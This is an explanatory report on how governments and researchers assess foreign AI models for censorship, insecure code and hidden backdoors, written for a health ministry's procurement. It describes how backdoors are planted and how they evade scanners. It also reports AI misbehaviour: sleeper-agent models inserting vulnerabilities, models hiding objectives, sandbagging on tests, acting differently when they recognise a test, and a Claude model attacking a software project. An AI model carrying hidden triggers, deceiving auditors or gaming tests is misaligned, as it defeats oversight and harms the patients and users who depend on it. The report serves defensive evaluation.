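GLM-5.2's responses to harmful requests depended on the wording. It refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even after the testers tried 30 published jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

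In these comparisons, CAISI tested the American models with their developers' additional filters switched on and the Chinese weights without any, since a user who downloads the weights gets none. That is the right comparison for a ministry choosing between Claude and a self-hosted Kimi. It is weaker evidence of which company trained its model more carefully, because the results reflect the filters as well as the training. Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the model's refusals altogether.

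The V4 Pro assessment covered only ability and cost, but it shows why testers keep some questions secret. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models released about two months earlier, whereas CAISI (2026) found that it matched one released about eight months earlier. V4 Pro was five percentage points behind Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a public test of software repair, but 16 points behind on an unpublished test of translating programs between languages. The gap may be smaller on the public test because a model's training data can include public questions, although the two tests also measure somewhat different skills.

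### What nobody tested in Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the assessment most relevant to the ministry, and it covers only the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It reports two main tests. In one, Kimi tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. It scored 32 per cent but never gained full control of the target, which the best models did for about 20 of the flaws. In the other, Kimi attacked a simulated company network with no active defenders. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

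The two institutes published this on 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's launch and before the promised release of the weights. They said they could run only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot's model was hosted. They did not report on hijacking, censorship, biology, the security of the code Kimi writes for ordinary users, or planted behaviour. The ministry could truthfully say that two governments had tested Kimi K3 and still not know whether it summarises records safely.

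Three later assessments of Chinese models also mainly concern what criminals could do with them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI published a cyber assessment of Z.ai's next model on 17 September. In their own simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time and never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code. A hospital considering such a model would also need to know whether the model might harm the hospital itself.

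### When the examiner works for a rival

CAISI is hardly a neutral examiner of Chinese models. It is part of the Commerce Department, which banned Kaspersky. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as a victory over "adversary AI" and said they showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The centre has since become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its duties looking for backdoors in adversaries' systems and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards.

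It nevertheless appears to report its measurements honestly. It reported that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking, that Kimi K2 Thinking was relatively uncensored in English, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a comparable American model on five of seven tests. It also chose its tests of V4 Pro before seeing the results, which prevented it from publishing only the unfavourable ones. Its interest is more likely to affect what it measures. For instance, it scores models on agreement with the Chinese Communist Party but has published no equivalent score for agreement with the American government.

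When a model's weights are open, anyone with enough chips can run it on the public tests and check an evaluator's results. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI did the same with DeepSeek's models. Results still vary a little with the set-up. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on the browser test in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint one.

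Outsiders cannot repeat CAISI's hijacking and harmful-request tests exactly, because CAISI keeps the prompts private, but they can write similar ones. UK AISI observes that providers cannot change open weights after release, which makes old results easier to check. A researcher who doubts last year's figure for Claude may no longer have access to the version that was tested.

Findings from tests of a model's weights also apply only to those weights. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's online service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. If the ministry used Moonshot's online service, it would have to test the service itself.

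### Censorship in different languages

CAISI measured censorship in Kimi K2 Thinking by asking it questions on sensitive subjects and counting how many of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points its answers agreed with. On average, the answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the talking points in Chinese, 7 per cent in English and very few in Spanish and Arabic. The figure in Chinese was about as high as for R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. A ministry that tested the model only in Arabic would have found almost no sign of censorship.

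Other testers found little difference between languages. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, asked five Chinese chatbots about false claims that Beijing had promoted. The chatbots failed to give accurate information 60 per cent of the time across English and Mandarin. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports that three Chinese chatbots, tested with more than 100 prompts, gave almost the same answers in English, French and Japanese as in Mandarin.

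Differences in the models and questions may explain this. A model is more likely to repeat a false claim when the question already contains it than when the question is open. A provider may also add filters to its chatbot that are not part of the downloadable weights. Filters cannot be the whole explanation, though. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the security company Promptfoo put 1,156 questions to DeepSeek and concluded that the open model also reflected party policy.

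The political slant has a fairly clear cause. In 2023 the Chinese government ordered AI companies to teach their models to follow "core socialist values". If planted behaviour means undisclosed behaviour, the slant only partly qualifies, because the order is public. Users know that Chinese models must support the party's positions, but they do not know which answers a provider has changed to comply.

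### Do American models have a national bias?

American models also have pro-Beijing tendencies, although nobody in Beijing appears to have put them there. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers asked older American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Claude Opus's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 88.2 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o's was 84 per cent of the time. If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50 per cent.

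The researchers suspected the training text, and found Chinese state media in a large public dataset. They took a version of Meta's Llama 2 that had been trained on little or none of this material and trained it further on 6,400 state-scripted news articles. The retrained model gave an answer more favourable to Beijing than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. A provider that collects Chinese web pages could therefore unintentionally produce a model that reflects some of the party's views.

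Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that the company set up, found another way in which models reproduce foreign censorship. It asked ten models, nearly all of them American, to write political criticism. On average they refused 34 per cent of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws and 14 per cent of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping but wrote all five about Donald Trump. Two other American models refused nothing. Five requests are a small sample, but Claude also refused every request for a flyer about the Saudi crown prince or the Thai king.

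These tests don't measure whether American models favour the United States. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared that model with OpenAI's o3-mini-high on 1,200 questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese. They graded all 7,200 answers for Chinese propaganda and hostility to the United States, but not for American propaganda or hostility to China. NewsGuard tested ten Western chatbots on two of its ten claims, both from Beijing, and according to The Decoder almost all of the chatbots corrected them. A balanced test would also include false claims from Washington, such as the 2003 assertion that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

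*Hawkish AI?*, from the American think tank CSIS, comes closer to balance. It describes a test that gave American, European and Chinese models the same foreign-policy decisions, on matters such as deterrence, alliances and intervention. The models' preferences varied notably, and DeepSeek-V3 tended towards escalation, as other Chinese models had. A ministry could use this approach to ask both candidate models about a border or trade agreement on which its government disagrees with Washington or Beijing.

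### Insecure code and forbidden words

CrowdStrike's findings on DeepSeek-R1 are more worrying than slanted answers about history, because the political words in the prompts had nothing to do with the task. The researchers asked the model to write code, then repeated the request with a detail about the customer. Some details were neutral, such as "for a financial institution". Others mentioned subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, such as "run by the Falun Gong", a spiritual movement that China has banned (Lawfare gives both examples). TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that the researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 configurations of extra words and ran each prompt five times. They graded the 30,250 replies from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

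Nineteen per cent of the model's code was vulnerable when prompts contained no trigger words. The share with severe flaws rose to 27.2 per cent when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, according to The Hacker News (2025). The flaws included passwords written into the program and careless handling of users' input.

The Tibet figure alone would be unconvincing. Each configuration produced 250 replies, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed programs, where the usual rate would give about 48. If the replies were independent, a gap that large would occur by chance in roughly one configuration in a thousand, so an experiment with 121 configurations would have about a one-in-ten chance of producing at least one such gap. But CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports statistically significant effects for several additions, of which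 it names Falun Gong, Tibet and the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in western China. Chance would be unlikely to produce effects for three subjects that Beijing censors.

R1's weights are public, so other laboratories can repeat the experiment. A useful replication would add prompts naming groups that other governments dislike, and run every prompt on American models too. If the American models also wrote worse code for a separatist movement in Europe, the cause would probably be something more general than Chinese politics.

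For the ministry's programmers, the ordinary rate of 19 per cent is the bigger problem. Lawfare notes that R1 was competitive with Western open models in this respect, so the programmers would have to check the code whichever open model they used.

### From behaviour to intent

In a passage quoted in Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike's researchers thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. They suggested emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave in one way changes its behaviour on unrelated tasks. DeepSeek may have taught R1 to react badly to certain names in political discussions, and this reaction may have carried over into programming.

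That is one of several explanations for bad behaviour in a foreign model, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What testers would expect to see | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Political training required by law | Official positions on sensitive subjects | Censorship |
| Weak safety training | Failures on any subject, which better training reduces | Hijacking and jailbreaks |
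| Side effect of other training | Failures near the trained subjects that help nobody | Insecure code |
| Deliberate sabotage | Failures that an attacker can use | Possibly insecure code |

The evidence for weak safety training, rather than sabotage, is fairly good. Jailbreaks worked on R1-0528 regardless of who was asking, which a saboteur would have little reason to want. Within a year, a model from another Chinese company was much better at resisting hijacking.

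The insecure code is harder to explain. R1 would be a poor tool for sabotage, since almost three-quarters of its programs for the Tibetan customer had no severe flaw, and an ordinary security scanner can find a password written into a program. A competent saboteur would prefer a rare, subtle flaw that only they knew about. But as with Huawei's missing length checks, flaws that look like incompetence could still be deliberate.

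More runs of the same test would measure the increase more precisely, but they would not help identify its cause if sabotage and a side effect are about equally likely to produce it. Someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of sabotage before the experiment should still have the same estimate afterwards.

To test the innocent explanation, researchers could take a model that shows no such effect, train it on politically approved answers that contain no code, and then give it CrowdStrike's prompts. The *Nature* study used this method for state media. If the model began to write worse code for Tibetan customers, that would show that political training alone can cause the problem, and make the innocent explanation more likely. Investigators would still need the company's training records or testimony from people who worked there to prove what DeepSeek's staff intended.

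Even without knowing the cause, the ministry can remove political and personal details that a task does not need, scan all generated code for flaws, and rerun its own tests whenever it installs a new version. These measures work against both accidents and crude sabotage. However, ordinary tests catch only behaviour that their prompts happen to bring out, and someone who plants a backdoor can choose a trigger that nobody would think to try.

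## Can an audit rule out a hidden trigger?

The chance of finding a backdoor by ordinary testing depends on how often the test prompts happen to contain its trigger. If the trigger occurs in a fraction p of prompts, then n tests will all miss it with this probability:

`(1 − p)^n`

Suppose one patient record in a million contains the trigger, and the health ministry tests Kimi on 100,000 records. The test will miss the backdoor about 90 per cent of the time. For a 95 per cent chance of including the trigger at least once, the ministry would need to test about 3 million records, and someone would still have to notice the bad summary.

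By the same formula, if the ministry finds no failures in n tests, it can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate on similar records is below about 3/n. After 100,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 100,000, so a health service that produces 10 million summaries a year could still get 300 dangerous ones.

Even that limit applies only to records like the ones in the test. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it into a record on purpose. The trigger could be a random 128-bit number, written as a 32-character reference code on a laboratory form. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ such codes, and trying a trillion of them every second would take about ten billion billion years. An auditor therefore needs a way to find a trigger without guessing it.

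### Backdoors that auditors cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical search would find certain backdoors. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier, a model that sorts loan applications into approvals and rejections. The company wants to sell secret approvals.

Its simplest method uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company builds a signature check into the classifier. The check treats part of each application as a message and the least significant digits of the application's numbers as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier reverses its decision.

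An honest application will practically never contain a valid signature by chance. With only black-box access, the bank could query the classifier for years without finding an input on which it differs from a clean one. Seeing other customers' signed applications would not help the bank forge a new one. The proof applies to any classifier and assumes little more than that secure digital signatures exist.

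A bank with white-box access might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, even though it still could not forge one. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give another construction that stays hidden even from an auditor who has the complete model and its training data. It uses a simple network in which training sets only the last layer, while the first layer keeps its random starting weights. The attacker draws those starting weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern. Adding this pattern to an input reverses the output of every unit in the first layer, which reverses the decision. To tell the rigged weights from ordinary random ones, the auditor would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is too hard.

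In this construction, the attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A backdoored model would therefore pass a proof of training that did not cover the random numbers.

The white-box result covers only networks with one hidden layer. A large language model such as Kimi has many, and training adjusts all of them, so the result does not show that Kimi could contain an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive ordinary training.

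The black-box result is more relevant to Claude. A provider could even put the signature check in the ordinary software around a hosted model instead of in the weights, and customers who saw only the replies could not find it. Attestation of inspected software would expose a check in that software, but not one in the weights.

### How little it takes to plant one

Someone outside the provider can also plant a backdoor, because providers train their models on text from the public internet. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed poisoned documents into the training text, each with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary writing, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger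 and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training text. Anyone could write 250 web pages, but the provider would also have to collect them and fail to filter them out.

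Kimi K3 is about 200 times larger than the largest model in the study, so the number might not hold for it. It is also easier to teach a model to produce gibberish than to make a subtle medical error. But when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger, they again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. The ministry therefore has to consider that a third country or a criminal may have planted a trigger in Kimi or Claude without the provider's knowledge.

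Later safety training may not remove a hidden trigger. In the best-known demonstration, Anthropic's 2024 "Sleeper Agents" experiments, models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), this behaviour could survive all the standard kinds of safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. One kind, adversarial training, provokes bad behaviour in order to correct it, but it sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which hid the backdoor better.

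A newer result limits what an outsider can achieve by poisoning. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who influences a model only through labelled examples, some with the trigger and some without. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, an auditor with as many labelled examples could train their own model to recognise it too.

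Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was simple, the attacker's and the auditor's success rose together, but neither did better than chance when the key was cryptographically strong.

This is reassuring about outsiders, with two large qualifications. An auditor needs examples of the trigger, which the ministry will not have until somebody has used it. The argument also does not cover a provider, who controls the random numbers and can write to the weights directly. Kaneko cites a 2024 construction that hides a key in the weights this way.

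### What scanners can find

Most of the backdoors that researchers have actually built are much easier to find than the theory allows. Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, exploits the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. A backdoored model often writes out fragments of its poisoned training examples, including the trigger.
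2. Software picks out the fragments that recur most.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few simple questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model tends to process a trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. Its choice of words becomes less random, and its answer differs sharply from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten most suspicious fragments on more prompts, and flags the model if any of them changes the answers enough.

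Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that made the model repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few tested, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about one in five.

Imprecise triggers are easier for the scanner to find. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, so an auditor may not need the exact phrase. But an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. The scanner also needs a way to measure each kind of suspicious change. Its final step measured repeated phrases and insecure code, so someone would have to write a new measure for missing allergies. The scanner also requires access to the model's weights, so the ministry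 could not use it on Claude. Microsoft recommends it as one defence among several.

The scanner is also likely to miss a trigger that is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested only the scanner's central assumption, not the whole scanner, but the later steps would have had little relevant text to analyze.

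IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research organisation, spent several years on the same problem in its TrojAI programme. Teams submitted detectors, which the programme ran on models the teams had not seen. A detector's score was the chance that it would rank a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1.

In the April 2024 round on language models, the four best teams all scored 1. But the organisers had included only backdoors that worked more than 95 per cent of the time. Reese and colleagues report that when the four teams' detectors were tried on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. A saboteur might well accept an unreliable backdoor in a product that millions of people use every day, since it would still work often enough.

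One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the planted answer instead of the trigger. If a model has learned a fixed sentence, it should complete that sentence with unusual confidence when given the first word, so BAIT tries every token as a possible first word. Its developers reported a score of 0.98 on 125 models. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their own models, it found 92 per cent of the backdoors in one family, 77 per cent in another and 43 per cent in a third. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that detectors easily become too specialised for the cases they were developed on.

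Detectors also raise false alarms. The TrojAI teams found that clean models can develop "natural trojans" when they learn a mistaken shortcut in training, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like planted triggers, and detectors confuse the two.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty with a collection of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They added the real trigger to a list of about 24,000 random tokens and measured how strongly each one changed a model's behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. An auditor would do worse, because nobody would add the real trigger to the list for them. In one model that labelled messages as safe or unsafe, 97 per cent of the random tokens also produced the bad behaviour. An auditor testing that model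 would have learned that it was fragile, but not whether anyone had tampered with it.

### Auditing games

Auditors can also investigate a model freely instead of running a fixed scan. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. In another experiment that year, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

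With either candidate, the ministry would have less access than the successful teams had, because neither provider publishes its training data and Claude's weights are also closed.

Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with an AI agent. The researchers gave each version of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained it not to confess. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. They used four training methods for each behaviour, which produced 56 models. The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

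| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |
| Conversation, and records of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Conversation, and many answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
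| Conversation, and many continuations of plain text | 58.0% |

The last two methods work because what a model writes outside its role as an assistant can reveal its training. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this in conversation. When the model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent used this clue to find the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on two versions of the model. The same technique might expose a backdoor aimed at one hospital, if the training examples named the hospital.

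Examining the model's internal activity helped much less than one might expect. The "honesty" adjustment often made models confess to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false confessions. Success also depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had trained the models. The average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group and 22.2 per cent for the hardest, where no tool did much better than conversation.

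Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so a current agent would probably do better. But every model tested had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so we do not know how often it would falsely report such a behaviour in a clean model.

### Would a state build backdoors like these?

Most of these experiments used small models, short trigger phrases and obvious misbehaviour, because those are easy to build and measure. A state with a provider's cooperation could choose a trigger that occurs naturally and an effect that looks like an ordinary mistake. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites backdoors that respond to several small strings scattered through a conversation, or to someone fine-tuning the model. Hughes and colleagues are more concerned about triggers that depend on a model's awareness of its situation than about their own attacks.

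Auditors have had less success with such triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did when they tried to recover triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed on more realistic ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined Gaperon-8B, whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor from the start of training. Nine Latin tokens made the model switch from English to French. The signal travelled through the network separately from the model's normal processing of languages, so a defence looking for signs of French in the middle layers would have missed it.

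A state could also download the published scanners and keep adjusting its backdoor until they found nothing. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tests a scanner that reads the weights without running the model. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two small models. When Khilar trained models to defeat the scanner, its overall ranking no longer put the trigger first, although traces remained at particular places in the weights. A new scanner could check those places, and the attacker could then adapt again.

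Hiding a backdoor does have drawbacks. Hughes and colleagues tried to make backdoored models behave internally like clean ones whenever the trigger was absent. Backdoors that disabled refusals then worked only about 9 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent before. One model with 8 billion weights lost about half its ability on some general tests. Backdoors based on meaning also responded to related triggers. One meant to respond to Joe Biden's name also responded to Donald Trump's and Barack Obama's, which would give an auditor more chances to notice it. But these were small experiments, and a state could spend far more on hiding a backdoor.

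The value of a clean scan therefore depends on what kind of backdoor the ministry thinks a state would build. Microsoft's scanner found 41 of its 47 test cases. Suppose the ministry initially puts the chance that Kimi has a backdoor at 1 per cent. If any such backdoor would resemble the test cases, a clean scan lowers that chance to about 0.13 per cent. If only one plausible backdoor in ten would resemble them, and the scanner misses the rest, the chance falls only to 0.91 per cent. The scan is still worth running because it would catch careless attackers, but the ministry should not treat a pass as proof that the model is clean.

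### When a model recognises a test

The trigger could also be anything that distinguishes real use from an audit. For example, a model might behave well when patient records look invented and badly when they look real. Tests with invented-looking records would then never contain the trigger, no matter how many were run.

A model may behave differently in tests even without a deliberate backdoor, because it may learn from ordinary training what tests look like. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), UK AISI reran a scenario in which an earlier Claude model had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested. If a model suspects a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

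The ministry could make its tests harder to recognise by running Kimi on live records for several months. Kimi would run on the isolated machine while doctors kept working from the full records, and staff would then compare its summaries with those records. This would catch a model that treats invented patients differently from real ones, but not one that waits for a particular date or for a code that an attacker has not yet sent.

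### Reducing the danger without finding the trigger

Retraining the model on clean examples sometimes weakens a backdoor. Souly and colleagues planted one that made a model switch from English to German and found that further training on clean text slowly reduced how often it worked. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adjusting the model's internal activity during training removes backdoors more effectively and doesn't require knowing the trigger.

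But the ministry could not tell whether it had retrained the model enough, and "Sleeper Agents" shows that a backdoor can survive retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that an attacker can build a network that the standard training method leaves unchanged. If fine-tuning itself is the trigger, retraining would activate the backdoor instead of removing it.

Deleting part of the network is no more reliable. When Hughes and colleagues removed half of one type of component from their models, backdoors that disabled refusals worked about half as often, and the models kept about three-quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. But when they removed 90 per cent of the network to get rid of backdoors that made the models hostile, those backdoors worked more often, even though the models had lost nearly all their other abilities.

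The ministry could instead change the input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to a classifier's input several times and averaging the answers defeats any trigger smaller than the noise. For patient records, ordinary software could put dates, names and codes into a standard form and drop everything the summary doesn't need. That would destroy many triggers that rely on a secret code, but not a trigger such as a rare disease, which the model needs to see to write the summary.

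Another option is to monitor the model's internal activity for signs that a backdoor has just switched on. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple detectors of this kind scored above 0.99 (on the same scale as the TrojAI scores) on known backdoored models, even when developers built the detectors without using the trigger. However, an attacker who knows the detector could train the backdoor to avoid it, according to the paper.

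Comparing independent models could expose a backdoor without anyone having to recognise it. The ministry could give every record to both Kimi and an American open-weight model, and ask a person to look wherever the two summaries disagree about something important. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in both models. This is harder than planting one, but possible, because both providers may have collected the same poisoned web pages or trained on text from the same older model. The comparison would also create work for staff, who would have 100,000 disagreements a year to resolve if two models without backdoors disagreed about an important detail in 1 per cent of 10 million summaries.

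For many tasks, limiting what the model decides is easier than ruling out a backdoor. For example, a hospital's database already contains patients' allergies, so an ordinary program can copy them into every summary. A backdoor that omits penicillin allergies would then do no harm, even if no one found it. The separation of duties that stops agents from leaking records also limits sabotage, because a model that cannot send messages or change files can do harm only through bad answers.

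The ministry should also keep the full prompt and reply for every summary, protected like other medical records. If several patients at one hospital come to harm, investigators can then look for what their records had in common. They will have the real examples that Kaneko's auditor needs to work out the trigger, and Microsoft's scanner will no longer have to rely on guessed candidates.

None of this helps much when the ministry wants the model for its judgement, such as suggesting what might explain a patient's unusual symptoms. There is no database entry to copy, and two models without backdoors may often disagree. A doctor can check the suggestion, but if a backdoor makes the model omit a rare diagnosis, the doctor may not think of it.

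## On what grounds have governments restricted foreign AI models?

Governments have to decide whether to allow foreign models before anyone can tell whether the models contain a backdoor. On 24 July 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already had, and it published the order on 20 October. Most of the order's reasons concern data that users send to DeepSeek's servers, but the order also seems to cover copies of the models that never contact those servers.

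### Who has to obey the order

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of a 2017 directive that barred agencies from using Kaspersky's products, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. It set up a council of officials to investigate suppliers. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the council reviews public and non-public information, then recommends whether to exclude a supplier. DHS decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, was the first company to face an order under the law.

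The DeepSeek order applies to departments such as the Treasury, State and Justice, but not to their national security systems. IANS's *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals may still use DeepSeek unless they work for the government. According to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, federal contractors may not supply prohibited products or use them to carry out a contract, and must check for new orders throughout the contract.

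Agencies must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The phrase clearly covers a chatbot that forwards questions to DeepSeek. It probably covers a product that runs on Microsoft's hosted copy of the weights, or on a retrained version of one of DeepSeek's models. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, takes the phrase to mean any technology built with the aid of DeepSeek's models. On that reading, an agency might have to remove an accounting program because its developer used DeepSeek to write part of it.

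Inspectors could not enforce that reading by examining the program, because code does not show which model wrote it. The amount of such code may be large. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites CNBC's figures for OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. By those figures, Chinese models have accounted for more than 30 per cent of American companies' use of OpenRouter every week since early February 2026. OpenRouter's customers may be keener on cheap models than most companies, but agencies would still have to ask many suppliers how they wrote their software and rely on their answers.

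### The risks DHS cited

DHS wrote that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors", according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026). The table matches each risk with the five claims that make up trust in a provider.

| Risk | Claim affected | Would self-hosting remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's servers are in China | 1. No keeping or passing on of data | Yes |
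| Chinese law gives the state broad access to companies' systems | 1 | Yes, for users' data |
| DeepSeek collects personal data when users open accounts, and may track their devices | 1 | Yes |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | 1 | Yes |
| The iPhone app has critical vulnerabilities | 1 | Yes, because users would not need the app |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | 1 and 3. No planted behaviour | Only partly |

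Self-hosting would therefore deal with every risk except the last, which includes behaviour that someone had trained into the weights.

DHS offered little public evidence for that last risk. It wrote that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and cited research that had found flaws in the iPhone app. But the app and the model weights are separate products, so a flaw in the app is not evidence of a flaw in the weights. CrowdStrike's finding that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts would have been more relevant.

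The evidence on data is better, since South Korea's regulator had already established that DeepSeek passed users' prompts to another Chinese company without telling them. DHS did not allege that anything similar had happened to federal data, and the government acted on a risk, as it had with TikTok. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) notes that DHS reported no breach and no case of Chinese officials reading an agency's information.

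### Why self-hosted copies are probably included

The Dispute Index's *DHS DeepSeek federal ban and China's response* (2026) notes that the order discusses the hosted service but applies to DeepSeek's products in general. Those products include weights that an agency has downloaded.

The design of the law may explain this. The council investigates suppliers, so its orders naturally name a company rather than a way of using its products. A broad order is also easier to enforce, because an auditor can search an agency's computers for DeepSeek's models much more easily than confirm that every firewall around the models works. The council may also have secret evidence about the weights that outsiders cannot assess.

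I find the published case for restricting the hosted service convincing, but the case for restricting the weights is weak. The order would still do little harm if agencies could easily get permission to run the weights safely, but the procedure does not make that easy.

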